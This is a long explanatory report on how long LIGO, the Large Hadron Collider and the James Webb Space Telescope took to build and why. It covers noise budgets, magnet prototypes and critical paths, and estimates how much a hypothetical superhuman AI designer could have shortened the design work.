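# How long frontier scientific instruments take to build, what they cost, and how much a superhuman designer could shorten the work

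## The three instruments and what their schedules contain

Frontier scientific instruments are machines that measure something no earlier machine could. Governments usually pay for them, and the makers often have to develop the parts before they can order them. Three examples are the Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO) in the United States, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, and the James Webb Space Telescope (JWST), which NASA developed with the European and Canadian space agencies. LIGO took 43 years to go from a first detailed proposal to a first major result, JWST took 33, and the LHC took 28.

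Part of that time was spent thinking, which a sufficiently capable AI might do much faster. Part was spent polishing mirrors, winding magnets, running tests, repairing damage and getting governments to agree on the money. An AI that only designs would not obviously have sped up that other work, so the possible saving depends on how much of the time was spent thinking.

### What the instruments measure

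LIGO detects gravitational waves, ripples in space that come from violent events such as the collision of two black holes. A passing wave stretches distances in one direction and shrinks them at right angles to it. At each of LIGO's two sites, Hanford in Washington State and Livingston in Louisiana, a half-transparent mirror splits a laser beam and sends the light down two perpendicular arms 4 km long. Mirrors at the far ends reflect the light back, and the recombined beam brightens or dims according to the difference between the two path lengths. The physicist Rainer Weiss worked out this arrangement, an interferometer, in a report for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), *Electromagnetically Coupled Broadband Gravitational Antenna* (Weiss, 1972). He explained that the wave changes every length by the same fraction, so a longer arm gives a larger change to measure. For waves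 from one candidate source, the pulsar in the Crab Nebula, he estimated a change of no more than one part in 10²⁴, which over 4 km is about two millionths of the width of a proton. Tremors in the ground, heat in the mirrors and the pressure of the laser light also move the mirrors, and most of LIGO's precision engineering is meant to reduce those motions.

The LHC collides two beams of protons travelling in opposite directions around a 27 km ring. Detectors at the collision points, including ATLAS and CMS, record the results, which physicists search for new particles. Heavy particles take a lot of collision energy to make, and that energy depends on the size of the ring and the strength of the magnets that bend the beams. CERN had already dug the tunnel for an earlier machine, the Large Electron–Positron Collider (LEP). *The LHC Magnet Programme* (Wyss, 2000) explains that, with the ring's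 size fixed, the energy depended on the magnets. The LHC has 1,232 main bending magnets, called dipoles, with a field of 8.3 tesla. Only one kind of superconducting cable could reach such fields and be mass-produced at an acceptable price, and it had to be kept within 2 degrees of absolute zero. The magnets therefore sit in superfluid helium at −271.3 °C.

JWST is an infrared space telescope that astronomers use to look for the first stars and galaxies and to study planets around other stars. Its mirror, made of 18 gold-coated beryllium segments, has to be 6.5 m across because so little light reaches us from the most distant objects. The US Government Accountability Office's (GAO) audit for Congress, *James Webb Space Telescope* (2021), put the telescope's expected sensitivity at about 100 times that of the Hubble Space Telescope. Warm objects glow in the infrared, so a warm telescope's own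 glow would drown out faint sources. JWST therefore works about 1.5 million km from Earth, behind a sunshield the size of a tennis court. It had to fold up to fit in the rocket and unfold in space, where no crew could repair it. The complete observatory was too big for engineers to practice unfolding it in a chamber that imitates space, so they tested the pieces and relied on analysis for the rest.

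### The dates

| | LIGO | LHC | JWST |
|---|---|---|---|
| First worked-out proposal | April 1972 | March 1984 | September 1989 |
| Start of funded development | 1979 | 1986 | 1997 |
| Approval | May 1990 | December 1994 (two stages), December 1996 (one stage) | 2007–2008 |
| Start of construction | July 1994 | April 1998 | March 2004 |
| First switch-on or launch | October 2000 | 10 September 2008 | 25 December 2021 |
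| First major result | 14 September 2015 | 2012 | July 2022 |
| Lead time | 43 years | 28 years | 33 years |

Lead time runs from an instrument's first worked-out proposal to its first scientific results. For all three instruments, the table uses the first major result as the end point.

The months for LIGO come from its chronology, and the 1979 funding and the detection come from its *Timeline*. The two sources agree on the dates they share in the table, but one dates LIGO's design sensitivity, the performance that the plans called for, to March 2005 and the other to 2006. "Switch-on" for an interferometer means the first lock, when control systems hold the mirrors steady enough for light to build up between them. LIGO's column covers two generations of detector. The 1989 construction proposal already described initial interferometers followed by advanced ones. The initial set ran until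 2010 without detecting a gravitational wave, and the advanced set, installed between 2010 and 2014, made the detection in 2015.

Sources differ on some of the LHC dates. CERN Courier's *Early days* (2008), a reprint of the magazine's June 1984 report, dates the founding workshop, held in Lausanne and then at CERN, to 21–27 March. Schopper's *From LEP to LHC* puts it in September. Herwig Schopper was CERN's director-general at the time, but September cannot be right if the magazine had covered the workshop by June. CERN Courier dates the start of development research to 1986, while Europhysics News (1990) reported a first meeting with industry in 1985. CERN's *The Large Hadron Collider* dates the vote of the CERN Council, in which the member states sit, to 16 December 1994. According to Evans (2011), in *The Large Hadron Collider*, the Council then agreed in December 1996 to build the machine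 in one stage. Excavation for the ATLAS detector began in April 1998, according to CERN's *LHC Milestones*. The result in the last dated row is the announcement of the Higgs boson, which Nellist (2024), in *LEP to the LHC*, lists under 2012. The research programme started on 30 March 2010, and using that as the end point gives 26 years.

JWST's dates come from *Key JWST Events*, a list by the Space Telescope Science Institute (STScI), which operates the telescope, and they match NASA's *Mission Timeline*. Their order is odd because construction of the mirror segments and science instruments began in 2004, at least three years before the reviews that led NASA to commit to building the whole observatory. NASA didn't set the baseline (the cost and launch date to which a project formally commits) until 2009.

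### Stages and the critical path

Scientists and engineers first settle what the instrument has to achieve and calculate whether a given design would achieve it. They build models and prototypes of the parts they trust least. Somebody has to approve the project, find the money and choose a site. Factories then make the parts. In integration and test, teams put the parts together and check at each step that the assembly works. Commissioning, which follows first switch-on or launch, brings the instrument to its intended performance. For JWST it meant about six months of unfolding, positioning and calibrating.

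NASA labels some of these stages with letters. In JWST's Phase A, competing companies made preliminary studies of design and cost. In Phase B, the winning team worked out its design in detail. Phases C and D covered final design, purchasing, assembly and testing.

How long an instrument takes to build depends on which tasks have to wait for others. Suppose a laboratory wants a small cooled detector. The detector takes 4 months to draw and 6 to make. The refrigerator, ordered when drawing starts, takes 12 months to arrive, and fitting the two together takes another 3, so the job lasts 15 months. If a brilliant designer halves the drawing time, the detector is ready after 8 months instead of 10, but the job still lasts 15 because the refrigerator arrives no sooner. The refrigerator and the fitting form the critical path, the longest chain of tasks that must follow one another, and only shortening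 a task on this chain shortens the project. Even then, the project may shorten by less than the task does. If the supplier halves the delivery time to 6 months and drawing still takes 4, the laboratory saves only 2 months, because the fitting now has to wait for the detector, which is ready after 10.

Something similar happened at CERN. Lyn Evans, who led the LHC project, recalled in CERN's *Switching on the Large Hadron Collider* that the line distributing the cold helium ran a year late while hundreds of magnets stood outdoors in car parks. A better magnet design would not have sped up the schedule during that year. *The longest journey* (Rossi, 2006) describes how CERN also ordered the heavy tooling for the magnets while engineers were still settling the best way to assemble them. CERN risked ending up with the wrong tooling, but the overlap shortened a critical path by at least two years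 without speeding up any single task.

### How to count the time

Five kinds of time cover nearly everything in the three schedules:

- design thinking, which is work that could in principle happen without anyone touching hardware: conceiving, calculating, simulating, drawing and planning
- fabrication, which is making parts, tools, prototypes, tunnels and buildings, and putting the parts together
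- testing, which is running hardware to find out how it behaves
- funding and decisions, which is waiting for a vote, a budget, a permit or a choice of site or supplier
- rework, which is doing a task again because of a mistake, a defect or a failed test

Each month is counted under whatever was holding up the project at the time. If engineers improved a magnet while the project was waiting for a vote, the month counts as funding and decisions. If a test revealed a fault in the sunshield, the test counts as testing and the repair as rework. Each rework entry also gives the cause, because a better designer could have prevented a design error but not a careless weld. Where the record doesn't settle what was holding up the project, the entry is a range.

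A project's schedule alone often doesn't show how long design took. JWST's stages overlapped heavily, and the mission passed its critical design review, the formal check that the design is finished, in March 2010, six years after work on the mirrors began. The two main ideas for LIGO's advanced detectors, multiple-pendulum suspensions and an optical technique called signal recycling, date from 1984 and 1988, before anyone had approved the initial detectors. Some of LIGO's design thinking therefore added no time to the project, because other things were holding it up in the meantime.

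Prototypes are harder still, because building one is partly a way of working out the design. Rossi counted about ten years of research, models and prototypes before CERN's first large call for tenders for the dipoles, then five years of refinement and preparation of industry, then only three years to make the last 90% of them. Wyss's account of the design changes suggests that the first ten years were a mixture of thinking and testing. In 1993 CERN widened the inner diameter of the magnet coils from 50 to 56 mm because calculations had shown too little room for a stable beam. A superb designer might have chosen the wider diameter from the start. From 1997 CERN changed the coil layout again because models had tended to become mechanically unstable close to the working field. Perhaps better calculation would have caught that too, or perhaps nobody could have known without testing a coil.

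The choice of start date can change the answer more than any of this. LIGO took 43 years counted from Weiss's 1972 report, and just under 26 counted from the construction proposal of December 1989. In between, MIT (1974) proposed a prototype interferometer, and the US National Science Foundation began funding research at MIT and Caltech in 1979. Most of the work on paper, and much of the search for money, falls in those 17 years. Counting from 1989 therefore leaves a brilliant designer little to speed up, while counting from 1972 can credit the designer with saving years when the project was a handful of people without a budget. This report uses the earlier date by default and also gives the later one wherever it changes the answer.

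The starting dates for the LHC and JWST are also matters of judgement. CERN's *Evian 25* lists a working group that in 1979 already wanted the LEP tunnel to suit a later proton collider, and Schopper says that he and his project leader kept the tunnel at 27 km for the LHC, although 22 km would have served LEP's main physics. But in *Preliminary performance estimates for a LEP proton collider*, Myers and Schnell (1983) left detailed design aside and advised against attempting the machine before the magnet technology was ready. The Lausanne workshop was the first to study machine and detector questions together in detail, though still without a cost estimate. For JWST, the 1989 workshop proposed a 10 m telescope in a high orbit or a 16 m one on the Moon, and NASA built neither. If those proposals are too vague to count as worked out, the start moves to the "yardstick" design of August 1998,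 which showed that a telescope like JWST was possible, and the lead time drops to 24 years.

### The question

How much sooner would each instrument have produced results if a superhuman designer had made the design thinking instant and excellent? This designer is a hypothetical AI that does all design thinking far better and faster than the best engineers but has no special power over materials, money or institutions.

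Instant thinking removes the months a project spent waiting for a calculation or a drawing, which are fairly easy to estimate once the critical path is known. Excellent thinking removes prototypes that taught nothing new and rework caused by design errors, and that saving is much harder to estimate. On 19 September 2008, nine days after the LHC's first beam, an electrical joint between magnets failed, helium escaped, and the relief valves were too small for the pressure. Repairs and improvements took 14 months. The bad joint was a fabrication defect, but the size of the valves was a design decision. Evans recalled that the team had estimated the risk at one in 10,000 per joint, for about 10,000 joints, so they should have expected roughly one failure. One could defend any estimate of the time a better designer would have saved, from none of the 14 months to nearly all of them.

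Plans from the time are not much help. Schopper quotes a CERN planning committee that reported in 1987 and expected first collisions by 1995 if the decision came in 1989, a gap of six years. The Council first approved the LHC in December 1994, and the first collisions came in 2009. Some of that difference was due to money, but a "what if" schedule based on the planners' dates would still be far too short, so the estimates have to start from the time each piece of work actually took.

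## Working out the design on paper

People settled the central ideas of all three instruments years before anyone built them, and the main arguments fit on a few pages. It took longer to find out what specifications to aim for and whether anyone could make parts good enough to meet them.

### LIGO's noise budget

Others besides Weiss thought of measuring gravitational waves with light. Whitcomb (2016), in *Historical Context for LIGO's Detection of Gravitational Waves*, lists four other versions of the idea, starting with a thought experiment that the physicist Felix Pirani published in 1956. In 1972, Weiss added a list of everything that would shake the mirrors or disturb the light, with a formula and a number for each item.

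Weiss's example had a 0.5 W laser and 10 kg masses on suspensions that swing once every 20 seconds. An instrument that measures a wider band of frequencies picks up more noise, so he gave each noise estimate as a displacement squared per hertz. The table takes the square root of his estimates and converts them to metres. Multiplying a value in the table by the square root of a band's width in hertz gives the noise in that band.

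| Source of noise | At 100 Hz (m/√Hz) | At 1,000 Hz (m/√Hz) |
|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| Radiation pressure | 1 × 10⁻²¹ | 1 × 10⁻²³ |
| Heat in the suspension | 1 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 1 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Heat inside the masses | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Ground motion through the suspension | 1 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 1 × 10⁻²³ |
| Gravity gradients | 5 × 10⁻²⁴ | 5 × 10⁻²⁸ |

Shot noise exists because light arrives as separate photons at random moments, so even a perfect laser flickers slightly, and the flicker looks like mirror motion. Weiss's formula for it is

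x² = hcλ / (8π² ε P b² e^(−b(1−R))),

where h is Planck's constant, c the speed of light, λ the wavelength, ε the efficiency of the light detector, P the laser power, b the number of passes the light makes in each arm and R the fraction of light that a mirror reflects. More power helps, and so do more passes, until the mirrors have absorbed too much of the light. The best number of passes is 2/(1−R), which is 400 for mirrors that reflect 99.5%.

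The same photons also push on the mirrors, and the push fluctuates. At half a watt, this radiation pressure noise was about a thousand times weaker than the random push from heat, so Weiss could ignore it. But it grows with the square root of the laser's power, while shot noise shrinks by the same factor. A 100 W laser would therefore raise radiation pressure noise and cut shot noise, each by a factor of 14.

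Heat makes the suspended masses jiggle. Well above the suspension's natural frequency, the squared motion per hertz is 4ω₀kT / (ω⁴mQ), where ω₀ is the natural frequency and ω the frequency of interest (both in radians per second), k is Boltzmann's constant, T the temperature, m the mass, and Q a measure of how slowly a swinging mass loses its energy. Heavier masses and lower-loss materials therefore reduce this noise. In Weiss's example it was larger than the shot noise at frequencies below about 200 Hz, and he calculated that a search for the Crab pulsar would need m × Q to be a hundred times larger.

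The ground shakes by roughly 5 × 10⁻¹³ m/√Hz at 100 Hz, about a million times too much. A suspension passes on only a fraction (f₀/f)² of that motion to the mass it holds, where f₀ is its natural frequency and f is the frequency of the shaking. For a 0.05 Hz suspension at 100 Hz, that is one part in four million. The isolation gets worse at lower frequencies, and below about 40 Hz ground motion was the largest noise in Weiss's example. Nobody had measured ground motion above 100 Hz, so the figure for 1,000 Hz is an extrapolation.

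Seismic waves also squeeze the ground, which changes its density and so its gravitational pull on the mirrors. In Weiss's example this effect was some 25,000 times smaller than the shaking that came through the suspension, but better suspensions don't reduce it because they can't block gravity. It is now a serious noise source at about 10 Hz and below, according to *"Sufficiently Advanced Technology" for Gravitational Wave Detection* (Saulson, 2019). Peter Saulson, who joined Weiss's group as a young researcher in the early 1980s, writes that workers in the field are still astounded at how many of the essential difficulties Weiss understood at the start.

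A wave with a strain of 10⁻²¹ changes the difference in length between two 4 km arms by 10⁻²¹ × 4,000 m = 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ m, about a four-hundredth of the width of a proton. In a band 100 Hz wide around 100 Hz, the noise in Weiss's example adds up to a little over 10⁻¹⁷ m, several times the signal. On paper, then, a design with a half-watt laser, a single suspension for each mass and arms of several kilometres was within about a factor of ten of detecting such a wave. Saulson points out that almost none of the noise terms grow with the length of the arms, so longer arms raise the signal without raising most of the noise.

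### What Weiss could not calculate

Weiss did not know how strong the waves would be. Joseph Weber at the University of Maryland had reported detecting bursts of gravitational waves with metal cylinders about a metre long, designed to ring when a wave passed. Weiss calculated that waves of that strength, arriving once a day, would use up the mass of the galaxy in 10 billion years. That made Weber's claim hard to believe but didn't refute it, so other groups had to build their own detectors. Between 1972 and 1974 they found nothing like Weber's bursts.

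The Crab pulsar was no better as a target. Weiss could calculate the strongest gravitational waves it could emit, but their actual strength depends on how lopsided the star is, and astronomers still have only upper limits on that.

A 1978 workshop in Seattle produced a useful sensitivity target, a strain of about 10⁻²², which would be enough to detect about one merger of two neutron stars (the collapsed cores of dead stars) a year. The astrophysicist J. Paul Clark argued that pairs of neutron stars were the most promising source to look for, because general relativity gives the exact form of the waves they send out as they spiral together. The discovery of one such pair in 1974 had changed people's minds. In an earlier paper Clark and a colleague had ranked supernovae higher, but the estimated number of neutron-star pairs had since risen nearly a hundredfold.

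That also settled the choice between cylinders and interferometers, which Saulson describes as far from clear in 1974. Much of the field wanted to keep Weber's cylinders and cool them to very low temperatures, which promised a strain sensitivity of about 10⁻¹⁸. A cylinder can be only about a metre long, because sound has to cross it at the rate of the wave. Light travels about 100,000 times faster than sound in metal, so an interferometer's arms can be kilometres long. Only the interferometer had a believable chance of reaching 10⁻²².

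A superhuman designer in 1972 could have produced a better noise budget than Weiss's and still not have known whether to aim for a sensitivity of 10⁻¹⁸ or 10⁻²². Telescopes supplied that information. In a proposal for more funds, MIT (1983) still called its required sensitivity a "guarded but optimistic guess".

### The Blue Book

Weiss and Linsay (1981) told the US National Science Foundation (NSF) in *Interferometric Broad Band Gravitational Antenna* that they would begin a design study of a large instrument. Richard Isaacson, who ran the foundation's programme in gravitational physics, wanted competent engineering as well as good physics, so the grant required MIT to work with industrial firms. Linsay, Saulson and colleagues finished the resulting report, *A Study of a Long Baseline Gravitational Wave Antenna System*, in October 1983. The report, nicknamed the Blue Book after its cover,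 concluded that building two large interferometers was "timely and feasible".

Much of the study concerned the vacuum system, which the firm Arthur D. Little designed, and possible sites and construction methods, which Stone and Webster examined. According to LIGO's *Scientific Case for and Overview of the Laser Interferometer Gravitational Wave Observatory* (1986), doubling the width of the vacuum pipe from 24 to 48 inches raised the total cost by only about 15%, so the team chose the wider pipe, which left room for several instruments. The engineers also considered a salt mine, which would have been quiet, but rejected it as too expensive. The team chose 5 km arms, the longest it could afford, and later shortened them to 4 km to fit a site at Cherryfield, Maine, though LIGO was not built there.

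Linsay and colleagues predicted the instrument's noise by assuming 100 W of laser power and active seismic isolation, in which sensors and motors cancel ground motion. They also assumed that light would stay in the arms for the best length of time at each frequency. Saulson writes that their prediction was remarkably close to the noise Advanced LIGO achieved on the day of its first detection, 32 years later.

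But they had predicted a noise curve that nobody had a design to produce. By the time of its December 1989 construction proposal, the team had concluded that it had no plan for reaching the 1983 figures. It proposed 5 W of laser power and simple passive isolation, which left the first detectors about ten times less sensitive than a near-certain detection required. The team acknowledged this in the proposal and promised better detectors later.

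According to LIGO's chronology, an actively isolated platform was first demonstrated in 1998 and Advanced LIGO's laser power in 2005, 15 and 22 years after the Blue Book had taken such hardware for granted. An excellent designer might have found a way to build a 100 W laser sooner, but there would have been no LIGO detector to put it in until the initial detectors were out of the way in 2010.

This delay did less harm because engineers could finalise the buildings and vacuum system without knowing what the later detectors would look like. Whitcomb estimates that these made up about 80% of the initial construction cost. The detectors of 2015 were installed in the pipes and buildings of the 1990s.

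### Pendulums and recycled light

The multiple pendulum, which LIGO dates to 1984, is a chain of hanging masses in which each stage filters the shaking that gets past the one above. A pendulum that naturally swings once a second passes on about a hundredth of the ground's motion at 10 Hz, and two in series pass on about a ten-thousandth. In 1972, Weiss had already suggested using several suspensions in series because their isolation factors multiply. But he warned that more moving parts have more ways to swing, and that energy leaks from one kind of swing into another. He thought the instrument's success depended heavily on the suspension and saw "no obvious optimal design". The 1984 concept therefore came from twelve years of thinking about a known problem, and testing it took even longer.

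Signal recycling, proposed in 1988, adds a partly reflecting mirror where light carrying the signal leaves the interferometer towards the detector. When a gravitational wave passes, the mirror sends some of that light back in, where it adds to the light that the wave is still changing. Designers can choose the frequencies at which the instrument is most sensitive by setting the mirror's reflectivity and position. The technique needs no new material, but the control system has to hold one more mirror in place.

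No LIGO detector used either idea until Advanced LIGO. Saulson says that the LIGO Scientific Collaboration, a wider group formed in 1997, took two years to write a reference design that would meet the sensitivity promised in 1989. He credits "a great deal of technological progress" since 1989, so a designer would have struggled to write it then with the parts available.

### The LHC and the tunnel it had to fit

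The particle physicists and machine builders who met at the Lausanne workshop in March 1984 started with a tunnel they could not change, and it set the main requirement. A magnetic field bends a moving proton into a circle, and the radius of the circle depends on the proton's momentum p and the field B:

p [GeV] = 0.3 × B [tesla] × bending radius [m].

The bending radius is smaller than the ring's radius of about 4,300 m because focusing magnets, detectors and accelerating equipment also take up part of the tunnel. The 1,232 dipoles each bend the beam over 14.3 m, for a total of 17.6 km. Dividing by 2π gives a bending radius of about 2,800 m. For protons of 7 TeV, or 7,000 GeV, the field has to be 7,000 / (0.3 × 2,800), or about 8.3 tesla.

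No accelerator had come near that. The Tevatron, near Chicago, used dipoles of a little over 4 tesla, and the HERA collider in Hamburg would use 5. In the LEP tunnel, those fields would have given protons energies of about 3.4 and 4.2 TeV. The United States planned to reach 20 TeV with its Superconducting Super Collider (SSC) by using a weaker field of 6.6 tesla in a much larger ring, 87 km around. According to CERN Courier's *Superconductivity and the LHC* (2011), CERN could compete only by raising the field as far as possible and producing many more collisions per second.

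To reach 8 tesla with niobium-titanium, the standard superconducting alloy, CERN had to cool it further than usual, because a superconductor can carry more current in a strong field when it is colder. Ordinary liquid helium boils at 4.2 K. The LHC would use superfluid helium at 1.9 K, which nobody had used in an accelerator, although French engineers had developed the cooling method on a smaller scale for Tore Supra, a fusion experiment. CERN also worked on niobium-tin, which might have avoided the need for superfluid helium, but dropped it in 1990 to concentrate on a machine it could have ready soon.

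Two beams of protons travelling in opposite directions need opposite magnetic fields, so the machine needs two sets of coils. The tunnel was too narrow for the two separate magnets of the SSC's design, so CERN put both sets of coils into one iron yoke inside one cold vessel a metre across. Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York had proposed this two-in-one magnet earlier, but the SSC's designers had rejected it.

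CERN designed its version of the two-channel magnet between 1987 and 1990, with no iron between the beam channels. The design saved about 15% of the cost, but critics, many of them in the United States, expected the two channels to disturb each other and spoil the magnetic field. Some people at CERN also doubted the design, so the laboratory ordered one long prototype without it. Calculations did not settle the dispute, which faded only when model magnets worked.

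By 1984, other laboratories already had the main ideas for the LHC, and an inspired designer could have combined them in an afternoon. But CERN lacked evidence that the combination would work in a tunnel full of magnets, and that evidence had to come from hardware.

### Why JWST had to fold

In 1996 a committee of astronomers led by Alan Dressler recommended a smaller telescope than the 1989 workshop had proposed, an infrared one with a mirror at least 4 m across. The mission passed a NASA review the same year, and the first contracts to develop designs followed in 1998 (Menzel, Parrish and colleagues, 2024, *Lessons learned from systems engineering on the James Webb Space Telescope*).

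Most of the architecture follows from the need for a 6.5 m mirror that stays cold. The mirror has to be below 55 K (−218 °C) and most of the instruments below 45 K. A refrigerator for the whole telescope would have been too heavy to launch, so the telescope has to cool by radiating its heat into space, which works only in permanent shade. The sunshield has to be about 15 m by 21 m to let the telescope point in enough directions. One detector, which works at longer wavelengths, has to be at 6 K, so it has its own small refrigerator.

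The largest available rockets had nose cones about 5 m wide, so a rigid 6.5 m mirror would not fit. The mirror had to be in segments, with a wing on each side that folds back for launch, and the sunshield had to fold up too. Menzel and colleagues regard the passively cooled design as the only option that met the science goals within the mass and volume a rocket could carry.

That reasoning takes an hour, but working out the details took years because changing one part meant changing others. The mass limit was so tight that engineers could not just add insulation or stiffness where parts met. One team could have met its mass limit by removing a reaction wheel, a spinning wheel that turns the spacecraft. The systems engineers refused because the wheels wear out and the spacecraft needed a spare.

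To see what a change would do, the engineers combined the thermal, structural and optical models of every part and ran them together. Each cycle took 3 to 6 months, and the project ran twelve during the implementation phase, which began in 2008. Run back to back, they would have taken three to six years. A superhuman designer might have cut each cycle to days, but the project would have saved less time than that, because factories were making parts during the same period and the engineers needed test results from those parts for the models. The engineers also had to use the models in place of a full test of the finished observatory, and the models worked well. In space, the telescope's optics performed about twice as well as required.

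### How long it took, and how long ideas waited

| | LIGO | LHC | JWST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design on paper | April 1972 to December 1989, nearly 18 years | March 1984 to 1990, about 6 years | September 1989 to August 1998, about 9 years |
| Only paper work going on | None to 2 years | 1 to 2 years | About 8 years |
| Idea settled | Multiple pendulum, 1984; signal recycling, 1988 | Two-in-one dipole, 1990 | "Yardstick" design, 1998 |
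| Idea in use | 2010 onwards | 2008 | 2021 |
| Wait | 26 years; 22 years | 18 years | 23 years |

Where each of these stages ends is partly a matter of choice. Here, LIGO's ends with the construction proposal, the LHC's with the first complete dipole design, and JWST's with the study that showed a telescope like it was possible. The Engineering and Technology History Wiki's *Gravitational-Wave Antenna, 1972-1989* uses the same years for the initial development of LIGO's antenna.

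The paper-only row shows how little of the time was spent on design alone. LIGO dates the development of laser interferometers to 1971, before Weiss's report, so the project may never have had a paper-only period. Counting from his report to MIT's 1974 prototype proposal gives two years. CERN was talking to industry in 1985 and began development research in 1986.

JWST is the exception, with eight years between the first workshop and funded development. Faster design work would not necessarily have shortened that gap. In 1989 NASA had not yet launched Hubble, which went up in April 1990 with a misshapen mirror that astronauts did not correct for until December 1993. A credible design for a folding 6.5 m telescope might have won support a few years earlier than it did, but NASA would probably not have paid for a successor before that repair. Most of the eight years therefore belong under funding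 and decisions.

The limit is easier to guess for LIGO. The Blue Book needed a sensitivity target, which Clark supplied in 1978, so a perfect designer with the same information could have finished the study about five years before October 1983. Whether LIGO itself would then have come five years earlier depends on the lasers and the NSF.

Design work continued during some of the long waits in the last row. CERN lengthened its dipoles from 10 to 15 m after 1990 and changed the collars that clamp the coils from aluminium to steel, and JWST's engineers were still running their models after 2008. But the pendulum and the recycling mirror had to wait for a detector to hold them, and a faster designer in 1984 would only have made that wait longer.

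## Building models and prototypes

A calculation covers only the effects its designers thought to include, and it needs data on the materials. The designers of all three instruments lacked some of that data and had good reason to think they had missed some effects. Building a small version was the cheapest way to get the data and find the missing effects, because a metre of magnet or half a metre of mirror costs far less than the full-size version.

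### Small interferometers

An interferometer with arms a few metres long is much too short to detect gravitational waves, but it is useful for studying noise, most of which doesn't grow with arm length. Mirror jitter of 8 × 10⁻¹⁸ m looks like a strain of 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ in a 40 m arm but only 2 × 10⁻²¹ in a 4 km arm.

Robert Forward and his colleagues at Hughes Research Laboratories in Malibu, California, built an early prototype in the late 1960s. They tested its readout by shaking one mirror by a known 30 femtometres (3 × 10⁻¹⁴ m). At kilohertz frequencies they measured a noise of 13 fm/√Hz, against the 10.6 they had calculated for shot noise alone, according to *Precision requirements and innovative manufacturing for ultrahigh precision laser interferometry* (2016). Their theory of the light was therefore sound, but they had fixed the mirrors to a vibration-isolated plate instead of letting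 them swing. LIGO's first 4 km detectors had to reach a strain noise of about 3 × 10⁻²³ per √Hz, according to *Gravitational Wave Detection by Interferometry (Ground and Space)* (2011). That is a mirror motion of 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁹ m/√Hz, about 100,000 times less than the noise in Forward's prototype.

Groups at MIT, in Munich and in Glasgow then hung their mirrors freely and looked for whatever disturbed them. The Glasgow group, whose instrument had 10 m arms, tried to trace every source of noise and find remedies that would also work in a much larger detector (*Gravitational-wave research as an emerging field in the Max Planck Society*, 2020). The Munich group moved to nearby Garching and in 1983 began a 30 m prototype, the first of its kind to reach the shot-noise limit (*Terrestrial Laser Interferometers*, 2021). The group had to remove every larger disturbance at the frequencies where it reached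 that limit, including any that Weiss had left off his list. LIGO later used noise-suppression methods from Garching (*A Brief History of Gravitational Waves*, 2016), and Weiss sent David Shoemaker, who had worked on the MIT prototype, to join the group there.

In 1980 the NSF paid for two American prototypes, Weiss's at MIT with 1.5 m arms and one at Caltech with 40 m arms. Ronald Drever, whom Caltech had recruited from Glasgow, led the Caltech work with Stan Whitcomb. In 1986 LIGO based its case for building the full-size observatory partly on how sensitive the prototypes were and how fast they were improving. In 1991, a year after the project's approval, the 40 m instrument matched the displacement sensitivity that LIGO needed (LIGO, 2010). Kip Thorne, the Caltech theorist who had started the institute's work on gravitational waves, reported in *Gravitational Waves* (1995) that in October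 1994 the noise in the 40 m arms was below 8 × 10⁻¹⁸ m between 200 and 1,000 Hz.

Besides keeping its mirrors still, LIGO had to use light to detect very small motions. When the difference in length between the arms changes by half a wavelength, the output goes from dark to bright and back. This cycle is called a fringe, and LIGO needed to detect a minute fraction of one. A prototype at MIT did this at LIGO's target sensitivity in July 1997. In September 1998 the Caltech group ran the 40 m instrument with LIGO's own arrangement of mirrors. Technicians were installing the first laser at Hanford that same month, so the last prototype tests overlapped with construction and probably didn't delay it.

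### Why LIGO went in two steps

In a short history of the project, Thorne and Weiss write that the 1989 plan to build initial detectors from proven technology and advanced ones later was essential to LIGO's success, because the leap from the prototypes to the advanced detectors was too great for one step. The prototypes had shown that small teams could quieten mirrors 40 m apart, but nobody had held mirrors steady 4 km apart or run a multiple pendulum, active isolation, signal recycling and a powerful laser together.

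The initial detectors therefore also served as full-size prototypes. Between 2007 and 2009 LIGO fitted them with some of the advanced technologies, then made another observing run with them before removing the detectors.

Thorne and Weiss were defending their own plan, and nobody tried the alternative. A designer who could simulate the whole machine might have gone straight to the advanced detectors, but that would have saved about five years at most unless the designer had also developed the laser sooner. The laser power those detectors needed wasn't demonstrated until 2005, and installation began in 2010.

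### Quenches and training

A superconducting cable carries current without resistance only while its temperature, its current and the magnetic field around it stay within limits. If one spot gets too warm, it becomes resistive and the current heats it further. The heat spreads along the cable, and soon much of the magnet has stopped superconducting, which engineers call a quench. Protective circuits have to detect the quench and spread or remove the magnet's stored energy before the coil burns.

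Metals near absolute zero need very little heat to warm up. A wire that slips by a few thousandths of a millimetre under the magnetic force can release enough frictional heat to start a quench. The wire usually ends up more firmly seated, so the next quench comes at a higher field. Engineers train the magnet by raising the current until it quenches, cooling it again and repeating. A poor magnet has to be trained again after it warms to room temperature, but a good one does not.

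The highest field a magnet can reach is its "short sample" limit. Engineers measure how much current a 50 to 70 cm piece of the cable can carry and calculate the field that a perfect coil of it would reach. Accelerator magnets normally run at 80% of that field or less. The limit is easy to obtain, but CERN had to build coils to find out how close they would get to it, and after how many quenches, because that depends on friction and tiny gaps inside the coil.

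### From one metre to a string of magnets

CERN designed a coil, supplied the cable, and had the Italian firm Ansaldo Componenti build a 1 m model magnet with a single beam channel. In 1987 it reached 9 T at 1.8 K, which CERN Courier calls arguably the project's most critical milestone. Bottura (2011), in *Largest of the Rings*, dates the test to 1988 and gives 8.55 T at the first quench and 9.3 T after four, at 1.6 K. By either account, the test showed that a niobium-titanium coil could work in the range of fields the LHC needed.

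The niobium-tin programme, which CERN dropped in 1990, also produced a good model. According to Bottura, it reached 9.5 T in ordinary liquid helium at 4.3 K, and reached that field again after two quenches when CERN retested it eight months later.

European firms then built 1 m models with two beam channels, while another team put HERA-type coils into a long two-channel magnet to test superfluid helium cooling over its full length. The long magnet reached between 7.3 and 8.2 T at 1.8 K in 1990 (Bottura gives 8.3 T and 1992). The short models of 1991 and 1992 passed 9 T, but only after long training. Some people were disappointed because CERN had advertised 10 T, but the coils had reached 90 to 95% of their short-sample limit, and Bottura calls the result "a badly sold success".

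CERN started work on full-size, 10 m prototype magnets in 1988, before it had those results, because its director-general, Carlo Rubbia, wanted the LHC ready by the end of 1999, when the SSC was also due. Italy's National Institute for Nuclear Physics (INFN) ordered two in 1989, about nine months before CERN had the money to order its own. The tooling had to be about five times more accurate than HERA's, and the manufacturers had to buy it for one or two magnets with no assurance of further orders.

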